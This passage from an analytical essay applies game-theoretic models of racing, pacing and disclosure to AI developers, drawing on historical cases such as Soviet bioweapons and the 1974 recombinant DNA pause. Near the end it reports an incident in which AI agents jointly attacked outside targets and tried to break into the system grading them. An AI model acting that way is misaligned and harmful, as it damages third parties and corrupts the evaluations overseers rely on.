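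Soviet beliefs about the United States mattered more. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists cited the possibility of the Americans catching up as a driving reason for putting performance before safety. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues were convinced the Americans had kept a secret programme. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has argued that the United States encouraged such suspicions by feeding Moscow false intelligence.

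Neither side had a good way to check whether the other was complying, because the convention had no system of inspections and much of the equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union placed its weapons programme in closed cities that were missing from most maps. The United States did show restraint, but to the Soviet government this looked much like hiding a programme.

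Alibek finally saw the evidence in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation. He concluded that the American programme had ended long before. He left Biopreparat and moved to the United States the next year. Like Rotblat, he stopped when he learned that the rival was not racing. His account is a defector's and may flatter him. He also had other reasons to leave, because the Soviet Union was collapsing.

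Mistaken fear may not explain the whole programme. Soviet officials may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, and the institutes that received the money benefited from the officials' suspicions. If officials wanted the weapons regardless, the Soviet Union's situation was closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a stag hunt, and proof of American restraint would not have stopped the programme. The surviving testimony is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

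The United States also gave up fairly little by holding, because it had nuclear weapons and its officials doubted that biological weapons added much. This makes the case less encouraging for a developer that would give up a great deal by holding. The case also bears on the fear of breakout, since the Soviet Union cheated on a large scale for nearly twenty years without gaining a decisive advantage. Even when an agreement is easy to break, the side that complies can remain safe as long as the forbidden technology does not decide the contest.

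### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, one of the pioneers, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When colleagues objected that the bacteria might escape and spread, he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in the journal *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed much of the technique and so had a lot to gain from continuing.

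By most accounts, laboratories observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the risk of each experiment. The most dangerous experiments would stay on hold. The American government issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

Nobody at the time could estimate the chance of a disaster. The letter described the hazards as possible and the evidence as limited. The shared belief in danger still led to restraint, even though it was vague. Several features of the case made restraint easier than it would be in most races.

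A rival laboratory had little to gain by cheating. The main reward was scientific credit, which biologists earn by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed the violation. Research agencies could also withdraw funding. An AI company or a weapons programme, by contrast, can benefit from work that it never reveals.

The letter also made the concern public. Researchers in competing laboratories read the same request at the same time and knew that their rivals had read it, which gave each some assurance that the others would wait. In a stag hunt, that assurance can be enough to get the players to cooperate.

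The pause held back little research, since it covered a few kinds of experiment for about seven months while other work continued. At Asilomar, scientists agreed to use weakened bacteria that would be unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, and researchers took about a year to produce a suitable strain. In the pacing model's terms, safety could catch up quickly, so a short delay meaningfully reduced the risk.

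Many of the biologists were also motivated by fear that governments would impose harsher rules if scientists did not act first. The pause therefore fits a stag hunt, but it also fits scientists protecting their profession from regulation.

Restraint became harder to maintain when the commercial rewards grew. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was competing with Harvard to isolate the gene for insulin, and a delay of weeks could decide who came first. The team used a DNA carrier before the authorities had approved it. The breach was small, and the team later repeated the work with an approved carrier.

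The pause was also far from universal. While academic biologists held back, the Soviet Union was building up Biopreparat, partly to apply the new genetic techniques to weapons. The two groups used related methods, but the academics depended on open publication and expected their rivals to wait, while the weapons scientists worked in secret and expected the Americans to cheat. These differences could explain why only the academics held back, but so could the difference between universities and a military programme under a dictatorship.

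Later experience suggested that most of the experiments were much safer than biologists had feared, and governments relaxed the rules from the late 1970s. This does not make the pause a mistake, since the people who agreed to it could not have known. But the best-known success of voluntary restraint involved a danger that turned out to be small, and waiting soon helped people to see this. Such an agreement would be much harder to keep if the hazard stayed both serious and poorly understood for years.

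### Why three cases cannot give a rate

These cases are famous because of how they turned out, so they cannot show how often fear of a hazard restrains competitors. Other cases would suggest a different pattern. For example, Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the United States rushed to build long-range missiles in the late 1950s because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. When it discovered the error in 1961, it had about 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Adding that case would make mistaken beliefs about rivals look even more important, while adding more scientific disputes might make voluntary restraint look more common.

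Every case also differs from the others in several ways at once, including secrecy, the size of the prize and whether a war was going on. To estimate how much each factor matters, researchers would need a list of technologies that somebody once thought too dangerous to pursue, including projects that people quietly dropped. The dropped projects are the hardest to find, because a laboratory that decides against an experiment often leaves no record.

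## Choosing what to disclose

Joseph Rotblat had to hide his reason for leaving, so his colleagues learned nothing from his departure. AI developers usually have more choice about what they tell others. A disclosure can slow or hasten deployment, depending on which belief it changes and what its audience expects their rivals to do.

| Disclosure | Predicted effect on deployment | Main condition | How it can backfire |
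|---|---|---|---|
| Every system is dangerous | Makes joint holding possible | Each developer puts q above its own q* and knows that the others do too | Developers that expect a rival to deploy anyway still rush |
| One developer is safer than another | Makes the less safe developer yield | Both accept the ranking, and the gap is wide | Each thinks itself the safer one, and both speed up |
| Capability levels | Calms developers that are far apart | The race is not very decisive | Close rivals discover how close they are and cut safety |
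| Progress on safety | Makes waiting more worthwhile | Developers don't spend the whole gain on speed | Careless deployment becomes more tempting |
| Proof of holding back | Lets a rival hold without fear of losing | The rival wants to hold and sees the proof quickly | The rival uses the time to catch up |

### Making a danger common knowledge

Suppose two companies, Aster and Birch, both think q is 5%, with W and L at 1 and D at 9. Each then privately finds a flaw that raises its estimate to 20%, so each would now hold if the other did. If Aster doesn't know about Birch's discovery, it expects Birch to deploy, as any developer that believed the 5% figure would, so Aster deploys too. If Aster learns that Birch has found the flaw, but thinks Birch doesn't know that Aster has also found it, Aster expects Birch to deploy for fear that Aster will, so Aster still deploys.

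*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge within a group. A fact is private knowledge if some members know it, shared knowledge if all of them do, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The paper explains that even a very long finite chain of "I know that you know" is not enough for safe coordination.

Private messages between the companies do not solve the problem, because the sender of the last message can't be sure that it arrived. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a paper on revolts and economic crises, summarises the classic results. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that no finite number of private confirmations supports the risky action, which here is holding. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in the same year that players can manage with less than full common knowledge. At a q of 20%, for example,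 Aster needs to be only 44% confident that Birch will hold. They also showed that this weaker condition still requires a public event.

Private estimates can prevent restraint even when they are nearly accurate. In this game, joint holding is possible once q exceeds 10%, provided that q is common knowledge. If each developer instead makes its own estimate, with a small error, a developer whose estimate is just above 10% sees nearly an even chance that its rival's is below 10%, in which case the rival will deploy regardless. At that level of risk, even a slight chance that the rival will deploy justifies deploying, so the developer deploys. A developer with a slightly higher estimate expects this and deploys too. The same reasoning applies to each higher estimate up to about 18%, where an even chance that the rival will deploy no longer justifies deploying. Private estimates therefore make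 joint holding impossible between 10% and 18%, where a precise public figure would make it possible.

A developer that wants a warning to produce restraint should therefore warn all its rivals at once and let each see that the others have been warned. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA warned biologists this way. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) suggests that members of a group declare face to face that they are willing to cooperate. It accepts that real groups never reach ideal common knowledge and have to rely on rough methods like this.

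Publishing a risk estimate doesn't help developers hold back if the estimate is too low. If a trusted public study puts q at 7%, every developer learns that the others will deploy. A developer that had privately put the risk at 20% and trusted its rival to hold back now has no reason to wait. A public estimate can also mislead. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) describes a 2002 result by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, in which public information moves people's choices further from the truth when they care strongly about matching one another and already have fairly good private information. A reassuring but mistaken public report could have this effect on AI developers, because each would expect the others to act on it and might set aside its own worrying test results.

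News about systems already in use can also prolong a race. In a variation on the model in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger persists after firms stop developing. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the danger. A firm stops when the growth rate of its profit falls below

(yearly rise in the hazard) ÷ (discount rate + current hazard)

Suppose profit would grow by 30% a year, the discount rate is 10%, and each year of development adds 6 percentage points to the yearly hazard. If existing systems carry a hazard of 5% a year, the ratio is 0.06/0.15, or 40%, which exceeds the growth rate, so the firm stops development. If they carry a hazard of 15%, the ratio falls to 0.06/0.25, or 24%, and the firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. It depends on firms being unable to withdraw the dangerous systems, since otherwise learning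 that the existing hazard is higher would be a reason to shut them down. A warning about the next system is therefore more likely to produce restraint than a warning about systems that nobody can withdraw.

### Publishing who is safer

A safety ranking changes the saviour premium, and can raise it for one developer while lowering it for the other. In the table, W and L are both 1, D is 9, and each gain assumes that if the developer holds, the other will deploy.

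| What the developers believe | One developer's gain from going first | The other's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems have a q of 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Both agree that one has a q of 20% and the other 40% | 3.2 (the safer one) | −0.4 |
| Each thinks that its own q is 20% and its rival's is 40% | 3.2 | 3.2 |

If both developers accept the ranking of which is safer, the less safe one holds off on deploying regardless of what its rival does, so the safer one can hold off too, as with the careful and careless developers discussed earlier. If each rejects the other's claim to be safer, both have more than twice as much to gain from deploying first as they had before anyone mentioned safety.

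The ranking must also show a wide gap between the two failure probabilities. With an average q of 30%, the less safe developer yields only if the gap exceeds about 16 percentage points. A smaller gap makes it less eager to go first, but it still won't yield. If D were 99, a gap of 1.4 points would be enough.

The less safe developer must also be very sure of the result. If it thinks the ranking might be reversed, so that its own q is really 20%, it yields only if it is at least 89% confident that the ranking is right. Few companies would have that much confidence in a comparison that a competitor designed. They might have it in a test that all of them had agreed to before anyone saw the results.

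### Publishing capability levels

Armstrong and colleagues model competing teams that give up safety for speed, and calculate how the risk of disaster depends on what the teams know about capabilities. The table applies their formulas. A higher μ means that capability matters more relative to skimping on safety.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
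|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because no team can tell whether it needs to take risks to win. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams are tempted to take risks, while strong teams can take precautions because they expect to win anyway, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader bases its precautions on its lead over the runner-up. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, while one that is at least 1 ahead takes full precautions. With two teams and a μ of 2, a lead that large occurs only a quarter of the time.

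At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. With only private knowledge, even a team at maximum capability never chooses a safety level above two thirds, because its rival might be close. A leader that can see it is 0.5 ahead takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when μ and enmity are both low, and to keep it private when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement requires.

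Complete ignorance is rarely a practical option. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that teams were in effect ignorant of their own capabilities, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A company that tests its models against public benchmarks is no longer ignorant in this way, and can choose only whether to let others see the results.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead assume that better performance raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They measure how decisive a race is by a number, m. A team with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time if m is 2, 65% if it is 6, and 88% if it is 20. In the version published in 2024, Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is less risky than private information except in highly decisive races. In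 an example with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public information becomes riskier than private information when m rises above about 6.

Public information is most dangerous when two teams are nearly level, and the danger depends on how decisive the race is. In a very decisive race, a tiny cut in safety could settle the result. As luck plays a larger part, the same cut helps less, so two teams that know they are level quickly become more careful. Weak teams that know only their own capability respond less to the larger role of luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues still find that a race in which nobody knows any capability is at least as safe as one in which each side knows its own.

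They illustrate the results with four historical cases:

- *A wide gap that was hidden.* In the missile race described earlier, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the false American belief in a Soviet lead by claiming in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages".
- *A wide gap that was public.* Argentina, Brazil and most other states able to build nuclear weapons have stayed out of a race that they could see they would lose.
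- *A narrow gap that was public.* After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American project, and the United States put up its own satellite within four months.
- *A narrow gap that was hidden.* South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they don't test it. South Africa also fits poorly, since the paper describes its rivals as behind without knowing how far. The missile case is more instructive about disclosure. The authors suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly disclosing its capabilities. But the truth would have exposed its weakness, so it had a reason to bluff.

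Tan expects the effect of publicity to change during a race. If monitoring shows that a rival is far from deploying, the leader can stop worrying about preemption and work on safety. Near the end, the same monitoring may show a lagging state that its rival is about to deploy, and the laggard may rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise expect races to become more decisive as researchers learn how to build the technology. Both arguments favour disclosing capabilities early in a race and more cautiously later.

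Tan recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, so that a laggard has less to fear from losing. In Bova and colleagues' model, it helps to agree on the sharing first, because firms that sign a windfall clause before they know who is ahead rarely want to withdraw once capabilities become public. Their clause can also make publicity less dangerous. In the earlier example, it cut enmity from 0.6 to about 0.33, which would lower the risk of disaster from 48% to 30% with two teams, a μ of 1 and public capabilities.

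If a leading developer tries to calm the race by publishing its capabilities only when its lead is long, rivals will take its silence as a sign that they are close behind. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) models a similar problem. An AI adviser learns whether a defender is strong or weak, and can prove it to a potential attacker. The adviser always reveals strength, because that prevents an attack. The attacker therefore infers from silence that the defender is weak, and the defender does worse on average than if the adviser had known nothing. In the model, the adviser can avoid this by committing to silence before it learns anything. AI developers could similarly decide in advance to publish on fixed dates, or not at all.

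### Hidden progress and proof of restraint

In the models by Armstrong and by Emery-Xu and their colleagues, each competitor chooses its safety level once, so nobody can respond to what a rival does. Visibility is more useful when competitors can respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* extends its model of racing and pacing to firms whose newest systems stay hidden until deployment. A firm that secretly stops pacing can race throughout that delay before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but never closes the gap.

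The table uses the same numbers as the earlier pacing example (α = 0.3, β = 0.2, r = 0.15 and g = 0.5), with a constant hazard whenever capability is ahead of safety.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which the firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years |
| 15% or more | Any length |

With a lag of two years, a cheating firm gains a lead equal to one year of full-speed progress, and it then earns 22% more than it would in a level race. That extra profit makes cheating worthwhile if the hazard is 6%, but not if it is 10%. Transparency about internal systems therefore matters most when the danger is only just high enough to justify pacing. It never guarantees pacing, because joint racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag.

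*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests placing an outside evaluator, such as the AI testing organisation METR, inside each company to track its unreleased systems. This would shorten the lag without requiring the company to release anything early. Continuous monitoring also lets two rivals see that neither has sped up, whereas a one-time announcement of who is ahead may show them that they are level and tempt both to cut safety.

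If firms distrust each other, faster proof that a rival has stopped is not always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that suspect a rival might keep racing whatever happens. In one example, if the model's unit of time is taken as a year, racing carries about a 63% chance of disaster each year, and each firm believes there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The results depend on how long a firm takes, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped.

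| Average time to detect a stop | What rational firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | Stop at once or race forever; both are equilibria |
| Between about 7 months and 2.3 years | Only race |
| Less than about 7 months | Stop |

When proof that a rival has stopped takes years to arrive, waiting for it is so dangerous that rational firms may be willing to stop together without it. When proof takes a year, each firm prefers to keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops. When it takes a month, a firm can accept the risk of stopping first because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. Even then, two rational firms may race forever, but the chance of this is at most 38% in any equilibrium.

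The exact cutoffs mean little outside the example, and stopping is permanent in this model. But the result shows a weakness in agreements with slow inspections, since a first inspection after a year may encourage each side to wait for the other. More frequent inspections would help, and so would building trust by other means. For instance, if each firm thought there was a 20% chance that its rival was rational, they could stop together even with a detection time of one year.

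### Who gains by exaggerating?

A developer that intends to deploy gains if its rivals believe AI is very dangerous. Suppose it thinks q is 5% and persuades its rival that q is 20%. If the rival then holds, the developer gets 0.50 by deploying alone, compared with −0.45 if both deploy. So rivals have good reason to doubt a warning from a company that keeps to its own launch schedule.

A company can also benefit from its warnings if they lead to regulation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits. This possible benefit gives outsiders a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't show that the warnings are false.

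A developer also gains by exaggerating its own safety. If it convinces a rival that its own system is 10 percentage points less likely to fail, the rival's gain from going first falls by 0.8. An admission that its system failed is more believable than a claim of safety, because the developer may lose customers over it. But if customers assume that every company's system has the same flaw, the developer stands to lose fewer of them, so the admission is less convincing.

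Outside testing can greatly change how much a rival should believe a warning. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 20% chance that all current systems contain a certain flaw. It puts q at 30% if they do and 5% if they don't, for a weighted average of 10%. Aster then announces that the flaw is real. Birch believes that Aster would certainly announce this if it were true, and would do so half the time if it were false.

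| What Birch learns | Chance that the flaw is real | Birch's average q | Confidence in Aster's restraint that Birch needs in order to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster's claim alone | 33% | 13% | 72% |
| A positive result from an independent test | 82% | 25% | 33% |

The second row assumes the test detects 90% of flaws and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. With the test result, Birch can hold even if it thinks Aster will probably deploy. If Aster sees the same result, and each knows the other has seen it, Birch also has more reason to expect Aster to hold.

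Testers can provide this only if they have access to the relevant systems, including unreleased ones, and can publish results that their hosts dislike. Tan's proposals for verification go further and include monitoring computing power through the hardware, mandatory independent safety audits, and requirements that developers be able to interpret their systems. Such checks are better at confirming what a developer is doing than whether its system is aligned. A monitor may be able to confirm that a company has paused a large training run, but nobody can yet prove that the resulting model would be safe.

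*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists drawbacks of transparency that the models leave out. Publication may reveal security weaknesses, expose trade secrets or delay progress. The report notes that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, which limits the work of collecting it. It also warns against "transparency washing" and stresses that disclosure does not by itself make anyone accountable. It recommends publishing to a wide audience, with a concrete plan for analysing the information and basing decisions on it.

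### Sharing a safety method instead of a ranking

A developer that really is safer can tell everyone so, or it can help its rivals become as safe as it is. In the earlier example, the two developers have failure probabilities of 20% and 40%. If both insist that they are the safer one, each expects to gain 3.2 by going first, and if they are equally likely to go first, the risk of disaster is 30%. If the safer developer instead shares its method, and both agree that this lowers the other's failure probability to 20%, each expects to gain only 1.6 by going first, and the risk is 20% whichever of them does.

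Sharing the method is therefore better than publishing a ranking that the rival would reject. The rival can test the method for itself without admitting that it was less safe. Sharing also helps when the rival will deploy regardless of what anyone says, because the method makes that deployment less dangerous.

Publishing the ranking can be better than sharing the method if both developers accept the ranking, because the less safe one then holds whatever the other does. Once it has the method and both have a q of 20%, it holds only if it is at least 44% confident that the other will hold. The method makes the developer's system safer, but the developer also becomes more willing to deploy. A larger improvement could end joint restraint. If both developers were holding at a q of 20% and a shared method cut q to 8%, each would do better by deploying, and the risk would rise from zero to 8%. The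 developers should therefore agree to keep holding before the method is widely available.

A safety method may also reveal how to build a more capable system. Sharing such a method could help a laggard catch up, and a closer race may be more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless list sharing technology among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest offering technology or other benefits to states that are too far behind to win, in return for staying out of the race. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, many states reveal their nuclear capabilities and gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. A similar exchange for AI would be easiest to arrange if the shared method made careful development faster without making untested systems much more powerful.

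### Judging a proposed disclosure

These steps can help a developer, regulator or outside tester to decide what to publish.

1. Identify the belief that the news would change and who would change it. "Our model failed a safety test" may alter a rival's estimate of that model, of its own model, or of both.
2. Work out each rival's best response before and after the news. If a rival would deploy in both cases, look for a disclosure that would make its system safer.
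3. Ask whether rivals would believe the evidence, and whether each would know that the others did. If not, arrange an independent test and give everyone the results at the same time.
4. Decide when to publish before seeing the results, so that silence does not give them away.
5. Consider the worst plausible reaction. For a safety ranking, assume that every developer rejects its place. For capability levels, assume that the two leaders turn out to be level.
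6. Choose the form that does least harm in that case. This might mean sharing a method instead of a ranking, or reporting that a rival is keeping to an agreement without revealing how capable its systems are.
7. Record rivals' launch dates, testing periods and safety budgets, then check them again after publication.

Changes in those records may show that a disclosure has gone wrong, although rivals may change their plans for other reasons. If launches move forward soon after a company publishes its capabilities, close rivals may be racing to deploy first. If testing periods shrink after a safety advance, developers may be using the improvement to deploy sooner. If several companies cite the same ranking as proof that they should lead, that suggests they dispute it. Companies that all endorse a warning but change nothing may doubt the evidence or one another, and an independent test would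 resolve only their doubts about the evidence. If companies begin to withhold results or exclude outside testers, later disclosures will be less credible, and rivals may assume the worst about what they can no longer see.

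## Applying the analysis to AI developers in 2026

During 2026 the leaders and staff of the largest American AI companies publicly warned that AI was advancing too fast to keep safe, and one company postponed a training run. Their statements express several different beliefs that could each be summarized as "alignment is hard", and the models give a different prediction for each.

### From a promise to pause to a request for tools

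In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment, whatever its rivals did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's main reasons were that catastrophic risk depends on what all leading developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down. This argument is about rivals' conduct and is compatible with any view of the danger. The simple game predicts the change if Anthropic had come to expect its rivals to deploy anyway.

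The change also made Anthropic's later promises less believable. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, argues that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them made future coordination harder. In a stag hunt, even a modest loss of trust can change a rival's decision. In the earlier example with a q of 20%, a rival needs to be at least 44% confident that Anthropic will hold, so a fall in its confidence from 50% to 40% would make it deploy.

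In June, Anthropic asked the industry to build a verifiable way to slow down or pause together if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. A later version lists 1,386 names.

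The main belief in the statement is about what rivals will do. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. Leo Gao, a signatory from OpenAI, added that no one was willing to stop alone. The models predict that such a statement will not slow anyone down as long as each company expects the others to carry on. The tools requested in the statement could have more effect, because developers can keep to a joint pace more easily when they can quickly detect cheating.

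John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. It does this only in part, because the signatories want the option to slow down but do not promise to use it, and most of them do not decide when their companies deploy.

### The September essay and the replies

Amodei's first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, combines the beliefs most favourable to joint restraint. He thinks the danger is close and that waiting would reduce it quickly. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, whereas current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In the pacing model, both high danger and fast safety progress make pacing more attractive. He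 also treats the danger as shared, and urges every leading company to act as if OpenAI's July incident had happened to it.

These beliefs give a developer good reason to slow down if others do, but not necessarily to do so alone. Amodei's plan follows this pattern. Anthropic took only one step alone, which was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. The other steps require coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments.

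Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but he says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In his second essay, he estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Even if American companies gave up all of it, they would gain at most a year, the low end of what he hopes for. Any more time would have to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead, which export controls might provide.

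*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Amodei's main competitors endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details were unsettled. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduced a post in which Altman agreed on the need for pacing and said OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too.

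Endorsing pacing should barely change a rival's expectations on its own, because a developer determined to deploy also wants the others to hold off, and would endorse pacing as warmly as one that meant to hold off itself. Altman's promise about evaluators is better evidence, since outsiders can check whether he keeps it. OpenAI had also delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen safeguards (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

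### Doubts inside the companies

The employees who spoke to Mills in November said, more specifically, that their companies' strongest unreleased models would be unsafe to release now. They disagreed about how much waiting would help. Mills reports that some thought the problems could be fixed, while others thought companies should stop training new models altogether.

Because the report covers both companies, each can now infer that the other's staff have similar worries. This is part of what Aster and Birch didn't know in the earlier example. But executives decide when to deploy, and several employees said that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks are. If an executive puts q below q*, a higher estimate among the staff changes the company's choice only if the staff can persuade or pressure the executive.

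An employee who resigns can also inform people at other companies. Gibson reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit a few days before the September essay and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Unlike Joseph Rotblat, he could explain publicly why he was leaving.

One option under debate is for a company to reserve its strongest models for internal use. This would still be a form of deployment, and rivals would find it harder to tell how far ahead the company was.

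### What the training delay postpones

Amodei announced the six-week training delay in his second essay, on 30 November. The essay puts more weight on relative judgments, because it treats the risk as one a careful developer can make very small. Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company's good practices spread because recruits and customers ask its competitors for them.

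If this works, rivals become safer, which shrinks the saviour premium. Amodei accepts that staying ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices. He also argues that it could spread those practices from second place. Amodei agrees that the strategy would still work from second place, but less effectively.

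Lifland's AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its other research continues.

Anthropic also committed to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models. Amodei proposes a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates how long such waits would postpone superintelligence, and Lifland estimates their effect on two earlier milestones.

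| Measure | Median delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The waits have a larger effect because they apply to every new frontier model. Researchers can still work with the best model already in use, though, which is only slightly behind. The two sets of estimates roughly agree, but both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so neither independently confirms the other. Both sets also assume that developers keep to the waits throughout the period. If a company as advanced as Anthropic does not wait, Anthropic's waiting may not delay the first dangerous system at all.

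The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the commitment far too small. In September he compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). His objection depends on the belief that only a full stop would be safe, which Amodei denies.

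### A costly signal or a small concession?

A delay can also influence rivals by showing that a developer is willing to hold. The delay is convincing if a developer that secretly planned to race would not accept the losses from delaying. Suppose W = L = 1, D = 9, and a delay would certainly persuade a rival to hold.

- A developer that puts q at 20% and wants both to hold would gain 1.8, because joint holding is worth 0 and joint deployment −1.8.
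- A developer that puts q at 5% and plans to deploy while its rival waits would gain 0.95, because deploying alone is worth 0.50 and joint deployment −0.45.

A delay that lowers the developer's payoff by between 0.95 and 1.8 would prove that the developer was sincere, because only a sincere developer would accept that loss. But 0.95 is nearly the whole value of winning. A smaller loss could be enough if the rival is unlikely to respond, because an insincere developer then has less to gain by delaying. With a 10% chance of a response, an insincere developer would accept a loss of at most 0.095.

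If Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, Anthropic loses only a few days of its lead in reaching them. The remaining cost is commercial, and investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, especially since the company had gone public only eleven days earlier.

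Outsiders also cannot tell what Anthropic would have done in those six weeks without the pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished training other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish the answer.

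Moving staff may be a stronger signal. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is transferring more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment. This reduces its capacity for capability research for as long as the employees stay off their old teams, and evaluators inside the company can see whether they do.

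Amodei also points to past sacrifices. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he said in October that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. Four months is a long time in this race. But a company can still use a model internally while withholding it from customers, so the commercial sacrifice may have been much larger than the loss of speed.

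The training delay is therefore a small concession. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader whose rival keeps racing slows down only when the danger is very high. Such a small concession is only weak evidence that Anthropic believes the danger has reached that level.

### What the safety findings changed

In August the evaluator METR published its investigation of OpenAI's July incident, in which a large group of AI agents jointly attacked outside targets and tried to break into the system that graded them. The findings concern OpenAI's agents, but a rival could draw conclusions about its own. Suppose the rival had put q at 20% for both companies, with W = L = 1 and D = 9, and expected OpenAI to deploy if the rival held.

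| The rival's reading of the incident | Its gain from going first |
|---|---|
| No change: both systems have a q of 20% | 1.6 |
| Everyone's methods are worse than it thought: both have a q of 40% | 1.2 |
| OpenAI is careless: its own q is still 20%, OpenAI's is 40% | 3.2 |

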